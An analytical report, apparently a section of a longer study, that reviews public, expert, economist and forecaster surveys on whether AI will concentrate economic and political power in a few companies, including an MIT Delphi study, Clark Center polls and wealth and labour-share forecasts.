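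Asking about the three claims separately would solve most of the problem. Respondents would first say how likely it is that a few companies will dominate AI. They would then imagine that this had happened and judge whether those companies would dominate the economy, then do the same for government. But doing this for all 18 scenarios would increase the number of ratings from 36 to about a hundred, and many people would give up or stop thinking carefully.

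### Why voters gave higher ratings

The gap has several plausible explanations, most of which apply more to AI risks in general than to monopolies. Voters may give high probabilities to bad events. In a 2018 survey by the research group GovAI, Americans on average gave a 60% chance to a conflict between major countries and 49% to the use of weapons of mass destruction (*Additional data analysis results*). GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* described the second event as killing large numbers of people. People who answer "about 50%" for nearly every serious danger will probably do the same for an AI monopoly.

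These numbers can also be very unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they were shown the odds of some rare events beforehand as examples. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less prone to this. If so, it would help explain why researchers gave lower likelihoods than voters. It would explain less about the gap on impact, which was twice as large, because respondents didn't have to estimate a probability there.

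Another possibility is that researchers understand AI better and know which fears are unrealistic. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The German experts' much lower rating for the destruction of humanity fits this explanation.

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know much about its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek the same useful things, such as money or computing power. Experts who knew more AI safety concepts also tended to see more risk. Learning about the risks may make researchers worry, or worried researchers may be more likely to read about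 them.

Neither argument is very relevant to monopolies. Judging whether a few companies will dominate the economy requires knowledge of production costs, competition law and lobbying, and an expert in training neural networks may know no more about these than a well-informed voter. Researchers do have some relevant experience, because they know which companies can afford the computing power for the largest experiments. A majority of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. That experience would tend to raise researchers' ratings of power concentration.

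The two groups probably also differ in their share of women. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). If Gruetzemacher and colleagues' researchers had the same mix, half of voters were women, and women rated AI risks 10 points higher than men (an invented figure), gender alone would put the voters' average about 4 points above the researchers'. To explain the whole gap in the middle of the scale, women's ratings would have to be about 19 points higher than men's for likelihood and 38 points higher for impact. Gender could therefore account for part of the likelihood gap, but probably not for much of the impact gap.

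The most convincing explanation is that researchers expect more good from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared 4,260 researchers around the world, surveyed in 2024, with earlier polls of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as AI's top three negative effects. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

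People who expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer may rate an AI monopoly as less harmful than people who expect little benefit do, because they think even the monopoly's customers would gain a lot. This would explain why Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a larger gap between voters and researchers in ratings of impact than of likelihood. Consistent with this, the German study found that perceived risks counted about half as much as perceived benefits in the public's overall opinion of AI, but only about a third as much in the experts' opinion.

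Researchers could be optimistic because they know more about AI or because their careers benefit from enthusiasm about it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, about three quarters of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so company loyalty can't be the main reason for the optimism. The response rate was 7.6%, so the survey may have attracted people with particular views, though its sample is far larger than Gruetzemacher and colleagues'.

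Other surveys show that the gap depends on the subject and on who counts as an expert. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, Pew Research Center found that the US public and AI experts were both highly concerned about inaccurate information, but the public worried more than the experts about job losses. In late 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* asked similar questions about life in 2040, a date within the range that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used. Its experts came from technology more broadly and were not a scientific sample. Privacy was the top worry for both groups, and large shares of both were also concerned about wealth inequality and politics.

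Voters and experts therefore often seem to share the same worries, including the economic risks of AI. Voters' higher ratings in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey are better evidence of lower enthusiasm for AI than of a different theory of how companies gain power.

### Who should manage the risks, and how fast AI should advance

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked who should manage AI risks. Voters and researchers both preferred international oversight to management by national governments or by the companies themselves. Their distrust of corporate self-regulation is consistent with concern about corporate power, but people who don't expect any company to become a monopoly can still doubt that companies will prevent accidents or misuse.

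The preference for international oversight is hard to apply to monopolies, because no international body can break up a company or block a merger worldwide. National authorities and the European Commission make these decisions, and they have often disagreed about the same technology companies. An international agency could perhaps set safety standards for AI and leave market power to those authorities. Respondents were asked about AI risks as a whole, so their answers don't show whether they would have wanted this division.

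Voters wanted slower AI development than researchers did. The voters' answer is probably reliable, because Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also found clear support among the US public for slowing AI down. Grace and colleagues' much larger survey is a better guide to researchers' views. They asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one, so researchers had no common position for voters to disagree with.

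Wanting slower AI progress does not necessarily mean wanting less concentration. A slowdown could help smaller developers catch up, but it could also protect the leading companies if it came from costly rules. Voters who want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs may not have considered either effect.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policy should balance efforts across all types of AI risk, instead of choosing between present harms and possible future catastrophes. That is reasonable, since respondents rated many risks fairly high. But equal concern doesn't imply equal spending, because some risks are much cheaper to reduce than others. A government can ban an exclusive distribution deal for very little money, but keeping several independent developers at the frontier could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

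## How AI and risk specialists rate power concentration

Specialists tend to rate power concentration among the most serious AI risks when a survey lists it, but few AI researchers mention it when they can name any worry. Much of this difference comes from how the surveys asked their questions.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Nearly half worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies.

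The experts judged 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. One was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which the study defines as AI-driven concentration of power and resources "within certain entities or groups", leading to unequal benefits and a more unequal society. This is broader than the prediction about a few companies, because the group that gains power could be a government, and an expert who worries mainly about inequality could rate the risk highly without expecting any company to gain control. The period is also much shorter than the prediction's ten to twenty years.

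Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 80 of them rated this one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective measures by companies and governments. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

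| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

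"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or countries race to release AI before it is safe. The order of the five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last.

A mean severity of 3.47 is about halfway between "substantial" and "severe". For example, an expert would get this mean by assigning 4% to negligible harm, 14% to minor, 31% to substantial, 33% to severe and 18% to catastrophic.

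The experts disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe. With 80 answers, an interval from 12.1 to 24.8% implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The average and spread would be roughly the same if five out of six experts had said 5% and the sixth had said 83%. The real answers were surely more varied, but many must have been well below 18% and some far above it. The study found that experts disagreed more about risks like this one, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate.

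People who specialise in a risk may have chosen it because it worries them. The study acknowledges this, and notes that experts on a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts. However, concern about power centralisation extended beyond the 80 specialists. When all 272 experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) got more votes than power centralisation (23.5%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%.

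### What counts as a catastrophe

The study counts harm as catastrophic if it reaches the threshold in any one of ten areas. The thresholds include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than that each year.

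For power centralisation, $100 billion is still a very low threshold. Spread over five years, it is $20 billion a year, or about 0.07% of the US economy. If Nvidia's market power raised its data-centre revenue by 5%, its customers would lose about that much. One expert made a similar point about unemployment, noting that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

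It isn't clear whether higher prices should count as harm, since the seller gains what its customers lose. If they do, 18% looks surprisingly low, because AI suppliers could plausibly overcharge by $20 billion a year with little noticeable change. Many experts therefore probably had something worse in mind, such as the end of democratic government. According to the study, its thresholds may not be equivalent, and authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

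The 18% is not an estimate of the chance that a few companies will gain extreme influence. Companies could do $100 billion of damage through high prices and still have little power over governments. They could also gain great influence over governments after 2030, which the question didn't cover. The rating is better evidence that specialists take the risk seriously than of how likely it is.

### Why the experts expect the risk to persist

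The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by about 39%, from 18% to 11%. They estimated a reduction of 58% for competitive dynamics, and a little over 40% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. They therefore seem to think that power centralisation is harder to reduce than the other risks for which both figures are available. But the study described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined new safety tests and another the break-up of Google.

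The study includes expert comments chosen to represent common views and include distinct arguments. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most "stubbornly persistent" risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits and use them to get further ahead.

Another expert pointed out that pragmatic measures would target safety, not competition, and that antitrust cases are slow. They expected established companies to squeeze new AI labs by controlling computing power and distribution, making exclusive deals, bundling products and suing over intellectual property. Some highly valued start-ups would then close or sell themselves cheaply. But the expert put the resulting losses at $100 million to $10 billion, which is "severe" rather than catastrophic on the study's scale.

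A third expert noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 38% of the index's value. The expert described most of them as AI companies and thought their share had roughly quadrupled in five years. That growth figure can't be right, because Apple and Microsoft alone made up more than a tenth of the index in 2020. A fall in their share prices could reverse much of this concentration without any change in what the companies sell.

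Other comments were about what companies would do with their power. One expert worried that very rich AI companies would buy land, housing and mines, which would raise the cost of living for ordinary people. Another imagined the three largest AI companies collecting huge amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance, which would make the companies and the government more powerful.

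These arguments are stronger for chips, cloud computing and access to customers than for the models, because no developer had a clear lead over the others by the end of 2026.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, concludes that safeguards built into AI models may not be enough for problems like market concentration, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. This seems right, since refusing to help design a weapon makes a model safer but doesn't reduce its owner's market share.

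### A small European panel

An earlier European survey asked directly about companies, which the MIT study's definition doesn't mention. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 experts on AI policy, and 29 took part in one or both of two rounds in 2024. Ten worked for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine were academics, seven were policymakers at the European Commission or Parliament, and three came from industry.

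In the first round, 22 experts each chose up to three risks to democratic societies from a list of eight. "Concentration of power to AI companies" came first, chosen by 12 experts (55%). Disinformation got 10 votes, and bias and discrimination got 9. If two of the 12 had not chosen power concentration, it would have tied with disinformation. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of European experts, the true share could have been between about 35% and 73%.

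The same experts also chose the most important gaps in the European Union's approach to AI. As before, 12 of the 22 chose the option about concentrated power, which this time specified the largest American companies and the threat that industry would capture its regulators. Europeans might object to these companies because they are foreign rather than because there are only a few of them.

Answers from the second round suggest that the companies' nationality wasn't the experts' main concern. The 19 participants rated possible responses to concentrated power in the AI industry from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They favoured publicly funded digital infrastructure, such as computing power (4.42 on average), and stricter enforcement of competition rules (4.32). They gave only 2.79 to growing large European AI companies, which they would probably have rated higher if they had mainly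 wanted to replace American giants with European ones.

The 55% is not a consensus reached after discussion, because Ojanen and colleagues asked new questions in the second round instead of repeating the old ones, and seven of the 19 respondents were new. They wanted to find out which policy options people disagreed about. The panel also included almost nobody from industry. The result is good evidence that concern about corporate power was common among people who work on European AI policy, but it can't be used to estimate how common.

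### AI researchers in their own words

Most earlier surveys of AI researchers, including Grace and colleagues' in 2023, asked for forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues thought such questions hid how varied and uncertain researchers' views were. Their own 2024 survey instead included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Power concentration, described as control of AI by a few dominant actors, accounted for about 145 of 3,718 answers (3.9%). It ranked 13th of 51 categories, slightly ahead of existential risk at 3.4%.

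Two other categories also concern corporate power. The behaviour of big technology companies accounted for 2.1% of answers, and the development of AI for profit instead of the public interest for 3.2%. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the share of researchers whose answer fell into at least one of the three corporate-power categories was between 3.9% and 9.2%.

The count also depends on judgement. Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team tried automated sorting but got better results by reading the answers. Karanam did most of this work and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. For example, one researcher complained of AI's "obscene energy use" and "increasing technocapitalist domination of life". The team used this answer as its example for the energy category, though it could just as well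 have illustrated corporate power. Another researcher feared that AI would make billions for a tiny fraction of people and ruin millions of lives, and the team used that answer as its example for inequality.

### Choosing from a list and answering freely

The three surveys seem to disagree enormously about how many specialists worry about concentrated power:

| Source | People who answered | Format | Share naming power concentration | Average share per option |
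|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI risk experts | Up to three from a list of 24 | 23.5% | At most 12.5% |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 22 European policy experts | Up to three from a list of 8 | 55% | 34% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 AI researchers | One worry in their own words | 3.9% | No fixed list |

The length of the list explains most of the gap between the first two surveys. The Europeans could choose up to three of only eight risks, so about a third of them chose the average risk. They chose power concentration about 1.6 times as often as the average risk, while the 272 experts in the larger survey chose it at least 1.9 times as often. Relative to the other risks, the experts were therefore at least as concerned about power concentration as the Europeans, even though the percentage who chose it was less than half as high.

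The number of risks respondents could choose explains much of the gap between the 272 experts and the AI researchers. Suppose 8% of people rank power concentration as their greatest worry, 8% rank it second and 8% rank it third. Then 24% will name it if they can choose three risks, but only 8% will if they can choose one. The remaining difference, between 8% and about 4%, is small enough that several other causes could explain it.

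One cause is that a list reminds people of risks they might not have thought of. A researcher who spends the day fixing a model's errors may not think about market power until it comes up in a survey, and may then sincerely consider it important. This may be why most respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the technology industry had too much say over AI research, but few raised anything similar in their own words.

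A list also lets people who fear monopolies, billionaires or technology companies' influence on politics all tick the same option, "power centralization". In an open question, they use their own words, and whoever sorts their answers may put them in different categories.

The respondents were different too. Most of the 272 experts work on AI's risks or on how to govern it, while most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents do technical research. The experts also answered more than a year later, by which time the largest companies had invested much more in AI. We can't separate these effects from the effect of the format without asking the same people both kinds of question.

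An open question is better for finding out which risks people already have in mind, while a list is better for finding out how they rank risks once they have considered them all. The list is more useful for judging how serious power concentration is, because a risk can be serious even if few people think of it first. Neither format measures how likely respondents think the risk is.

### The World Economic Forum's ten-year ratings

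In August and September 2025, more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and civil society rated the severity of 33 global risks over two and ten years for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The list did not include the concentration of power in technology companies. The closest risk was "Concentration of strategic resources and technologies".

That risk did not make the top ten for either period. Only 2% of respondents chose it as the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, slightly below the average of 3%. But the item combines technologies with resources, so respondents may have been thinking of minerals or energy, which makes its modest rating weak evidence of how they view AI companies.

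Respondents were much more worried about AI in general, at least in the long run. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years but 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Some who gave it a high rating may have been thinking of powerful companies, and others of unemployment or autonomous weapons. Inequality ranked 7th over both periods, and respondents considered it the risk most closely connected to the others.

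The Forum's respondents considered a ten-year period, which fits the prediction better than the MIT study's five years. If the Forum's next survey split "strategic resources and technologies" into two risks, it could provide a useful long-term rating of technological power from people outside the AI field.

### What the largest companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether large companies mention power centralisation, which specialists consider one of the most severe AI risks. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the MIT Delphi study, examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. It collected 539 annual reports and other public documents, used a language model to find statements about the same 24 risks, and had people check the results.

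None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation as a risk. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, and didn't have to describe a response. Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination by AI, 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

A few companies outside the sample may have mentioned power centralisation. Even if 3% of the companies ranked 101 to 1,000 had mentioned it, a random sample of 100 of them would include none that did about one time in twenty. Saeri and colleagues therefore estimate that between zero and 2.7% of the largest 1,000 companies mentioned it.

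Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI. These 13 acknowledged about eight of the 24 risks on average, and 11 mentioned discrimination, but none mentioned power centralisation. Across all the companies, there was no clear relationship between how severe experts considered a risk and how often companies acknowledged it.

This omission is not good evidence that executives think the risk is small, because annual reports mostly warn investors about things that could hurt the company. Discrimination can lead to lawsuits and cyberattacks can shut down a business, but power concentration mainly hurts other people and may be good for shareholders. A company that described its own growing power as a danger to society would also give competition authorities a statement they could use against it.

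Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but Saeri and colleagues found that companies rarely gave enough detail to link a measure to a particular risk. This makes it hard to tell whether companies are doing anything about power concentration. They also have little reason to reduce their own market power voluntarily.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks and on the risks most relevant to their industry and role in AI. They cite climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies.

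Disclosure would probably have less effect on market power than on emissions, because a company can cut emissions and still grow but can't easily become less dominant without giving up sales. Regulators would also learn little from general statements about power centralisation. They would learn much more from facts about exclusive contracts, stakes in rival developers and the terms on which a company supplies its competitors. The FTC had to use its legal powers to get such facts about cloud partnerships.

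The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies. Saeri and colleagues chose the largest listed companies as of December 2025, and neither was listed then. Anthropic has since filed to go public, so a future version of the study may be able to include it.

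## What economists and forecasters expect

Leading economists broadly expect a few firms to dominate AI, but they also expect newcomers to have a real chance. Forecasts for the wider economy are less dramatic. Even if AI progresses very quickly, the typical economist expects US wealth in 2050 to be about as concentrated as it was in 1939. These polls and forecasts are most useful for judging whether a few companies will dominate the AI market, and are only indirect evidence about whether they will dominate the economy or government.

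### The Clark Center's polls on market power

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago regularly polls more than 80 prominent economists, divided into a US panel and a European panel. They say how far they agree with a statement and rate their confidence in the answer, up to 10. In 2023, the Clark Center gave both panels three statements about AI:

- It is likely to cause a substantial increase in problems associated with market power in digital markets.
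- It offers substantial opportunities for new entrants into digital markets that used to be concentrated.
- It is likely to be "a highly concentrated industry, dominated by a handful of players".

The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines "substantial" as large enough to make a difference that matters. An economist who expected AI to worsen market power only slightly should therefore have disagreed with the first statement.

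In a later summary of its polls, the Clark Center reported that both panels broadly expected a concentrated industry whose firms have a great deal of market power, but also openings for firms new to digital markets. It described the panels' uncertainty as high. The summary is good evidence of the direction of opinion, but it doesn't give the size of the majorities.

### Why economists expect both concentration and entry

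Many economists on the panels expected the layers of the industry to develop differently. David Autor of MIT thought scale was extremely important for foundation models, but that many smaller firms would probably provide the services built on them. Jonathan Levin of Stanford found it plausible that parts of the core technology would be highly concentrated while applications were everywhere.

Autor added that competition between these services might still be weak within a field. Suppose three developers supply models to 40 application companies, and two of those companies serve each of 20 professions. A lawyer who needs legal software would have only two of the 40 companies to choose from.

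Newcomers can also replace the leaders without making the market less concentrated. If three new firms take over the market shares of three old ones, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index doesn't change. Jan Eeckhout, on the Clark Center's European panel, expected any new entrants to end up in even more dominant positions than the firms they replaced. A participant at the Clark Center's October 2025 conference compared AI with car making at the start of the twentieth century, when nobody knew which firms would win but an early leader could clearly build a strong position.

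Several economists expected established companies to buy their challengers. Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought open-source and medium-sized specialist models made entry possible, but he saw no evidence in 2023 that they would compete effectively with large foundation models. He also expected established companies to keep buying other companies to prevent competition. Autor gave the example of Facebook buying potential rivals, and said the outcome would depend partly on antitrust enforcement and therefore on who was president.

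William Nordhaus of Yale, who made the estimate of innovators' profits, was more optimistic about entry. He thought that entering the market cost little and that newcomers could threaten established firms, and he noted that Google had declared a "code red" in response. But he thought it was too early to say whether AI would be highly concentrated. Richard Schmalensee of MIT objected to the idea of a single "AI industry" because there would eventually be several markets, most of them too new to predict. He expected new products to help entrants unless economies of scale turned out to be very important.

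Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics gave the most specific argument against expecting concentration. He said that AI companies' ideas were hard to protect, that Meta was giving away its models, and that adapting an existing model seemed to work better than training a gigantic one from scratch. Rick van der Ploeg of Oxford thought that learning from data led naturally to monopolies, but also that many small newcomers could succeed with disruptive technologies.

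Events since 2023 have supported parts of both views. OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken Google, and open-weight models have become stronger competitors than Acemoglu expected. But the most capable models still come from only a few developers, as Autor's and Levin's answers suggested.

AI could also change concentration in the industries that use it. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which firms with different levels of productivity decide whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. In the model, concentration can change direction as AI spreads. A fixed cost can produce this pattern. For example, if adopting AI costs $1 million a year and saves 2% of revenue, it pays only for firms with revenue above $50 million, so large firms gain an advantage. If the cost falls to $100,000, adoption also pays for firms with revenue above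 $5 million, and many smaller firms can catch up.

### Whether antitrust investigations would help

In June 2024, US authorities were preparing to investigate Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Clark Center asked its US panel about the likely effects of such investigations and its European panel whether they were justified. These are the individual votes, with "strongly agree" counted as "agree" and "strongly disagree" as "disagree":

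| Statement about US antitrust investigations | Panel | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are likely to make AI substantially cheaper | US | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| They are likely to promote competition and innovation in AI | US | 13 | 18 | 7 |
| The need for competition and innovation justifies them | Europe | 30 | 8 | 1 |

The US votes come from the Clark Center's *Regulating AI* poll and the European votes from the Clark Center's companion poll.

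The Clark Center weights its published percentages by confidence, so an economist with a confidence of 8 counts eight times as much as one with a confidence of 1. On the question about competition and innovation, 34% of the US economists agreed and 47% were uncertain. After weighting, the figures are 39% and 37%, so agreement has the largest share. The seven who disagreed were the most confident, at 6.3 on average, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed and 3.7 for those who were uncertain.

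Autor and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale both thought investigations would promote competition and innovation but would not make AI substantially cheaper. Autor said the issue was innovation, not price. This makes sense if AI companies already charge low prices but could still use acquisitions or exclusive deals to keep out better products.

Acemoglu expected benefits on both counts because he thought so few companies dominated the field. He acknowledged that successful antitrust action would reduce OpenAI's enormous planned investments, but thought more competition would probably still improve innovation. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago thought antitrust action in such a new industry was more likely to stifle innovation, and so raise prices after adjusting for quality. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale was uncertain whether investigations would help, because the three largest AI companies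 were already competing fiercely.

Much of the large gap between the two panels could come from the different questions they were asked. Suppose an investigation costs $20 million and has a one-in-ten chance of ending conduct that costs customers $1 billion (the figures are invented). Its expected benefit is $100 million, so it is worth doing even though it will probably achieve nothing. An economist with these beliefs could agree with the European statement and disagree with both US ones. The Clark Center's *Regulating AI* summary reasonably points out that the Europeans must have expected at least some benefit.

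The two panels also disagree about technology companies more generally. In September 2023, 88% of the European panel and 53% of the US panel, weighted by confidence, thought that technology giants' dominance called for regulation or a fundamental change in antitrust policy, according to the Clark Center's *Regulating Big Tech*. Some 46% of the US panel agreed that existing competition tools could in principle restrain such companies, compared with 24% of the European panel. European support for investigating AI companies may therefore reflect wider distrust of large American technology firms as well as a judgement about AI.

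### A survey of growth, wealth and wages

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to forecast how AI would affect the US economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts received $100 an hour for up to ten hours.

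Participants forecast each outcome for 2030 and 2050. They did this once on the basis of everything they expected, and again for each of three scenarios describing what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
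- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical about rapid progress (13%), and the public slightly less (18%). These are the groups' median forecasts for the economy, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts":

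| Group | Annual growth, 2030 | Annual growth, 2050 | Annual growth, 2050, rapid AI | Richest tenth's share of wealth, 2050 | Richest tenth's share, 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 75% | 80% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 75% | 80% |

Each growth figure is an average over about five years. Growth has recently been about 2.4% a year, so the typical respondent expected AI to make little difference unless progress was rapid. Economists' most common explanation was that businesses take time to adopt new technology. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

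An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a large difference over 25 years. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts imply an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $43.7 trillion under their overall forecast, both adjusted for inflation.

The richest tenth of US households held 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023 and last held 80% in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of its study. If their share rose to 80% while total wealth doubled, everyone else would still be about 39% richer, even though their share would fall from 28.8% to 20%. Economists similarly expected a typical household's income to rise, with median forecasts of about $93,000 in 2050 overall and $100,000 if AI progress is rapid, up from $80,610 in 2023.

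These wealth forecasts are only indirect evidence about corporate power, because they concern the richest tenth of households, about 13 million of them, rather than a few companies. Some economists mentioned ownership of AI infrastructure and intellectual property when they explained their forecasts, but the survey had no question about how many companies would own these assets.

### What the labour-share forecasts leave for AI companies

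The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is more informative because it helps show how much money could move from workers to AI companies. The median economist expected it to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% in 2050. The forecast for 2050 was 52% if AI progress was slow and 45% if it was rapid.

The seven-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is a rough estimate of what workers would lose to faster AI progress. In a $54.7 trillion economy, that would be about $3.8 trillion a year. A few companies that kept all of it would be extraordinarily powerful, but if competition let them keep only a tenth, they would share about $380 billion. The economists' forecasts are compatible with either outcome. AI companies could also take profits from other businesses, so their gains could exceed $3.8 trillion.

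AI experts expected a larger shift of income away from workers than economists did. Their median forecast for the labour share in 2050 after rapid AI progress was 40%. They also expected a typical household to earn $95,000, which was less than the economists forecast, despite expecting much faster economic growth. They therefore seem to think that owners of capital will receive more of the gains, though not necessarily the owners of a few companies.

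The survey also asked about six policies, such as retraining and a universal basic income, but none was meant to increase competition. The policy aimed most directly at AI companies was a tax on heavy electricity use for AI, which 46% of economists opposed. Their opposition is weak evidence about whether they would support breaking up a dominant AI company, because the tax could also fall on its rivals.

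### Why economists disagree

Economists could disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different results from the same progress. Karger and colleagues separated these using the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is an economic outcome and S is the AI scenario. The first term is the average uncertainty that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is how much the expected outcome differs between scenarios. Karger and colleagues then split each term into economists' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them. For this calculation, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios.

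For the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, the results were:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty within a scenario | 79.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 19.0% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 1.8% |
| Disagreement linked to the chance of each scenario | 0.1% |

Knowing whether AI progress would be rapid would have removed only about 2% of the variation in economists' forecasts. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve.

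The result is partly due to the low probability that economists gave to rapid progress. With two scenarios, the variation between them is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rapid one. This product is 0.12 when p is 14% and 0.25 when p is 50%. If economists had given rapid progress a 50% probability, the scenarios would have accounted for about twice as much of the variation, but still only about 4%. Participants may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

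These findings suggest that to predict whether wealth will become more concentrated, forecasters would need to know how quickly businesses will adopt AI, what new jobs will appear and how governments will respond, as well as what AI will be able to do.

### Company valuations and democratic backsliding

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that surveys experts on AI every month for three years. Its members include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. LEAP asked about technology companies' valuations in its fourth wave and about democratic backsliding, a decline in the quality of a democracy, in its ninth. Forecasts on these subjects are more relevant than forecasts of economic growth to the prediction that AI will concentrate economic power in a few companies, but they are still indirect evidence.

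A company's value depends on interest rates as well as its expected profits. A company expected to earn $100 billion a year forever is worth $2 trillion if investors want a 5% return and $2.5 trillion if they want 4%, so its value can rise by a quarter with no change in its market power. Valuations can also rise across a whole competitive industry. A forecast that a few companies will make up a growing share of the stock market's total value would be stronger evidence of concentration, but it still wouldn't be evidence of control over government.

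Democratic backsliding can happen without AI companies being involved, for example when a governing party weakens the courts or rigs an election. Companies can also gain great influence over regulation while elections remain free. A high forecast for backsliding would therefore support the prediction that AI will concentrate power in a few companies only if forecasters expected AI companies to cause the backsliding or gain power from it.

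### The record of AI forecasts

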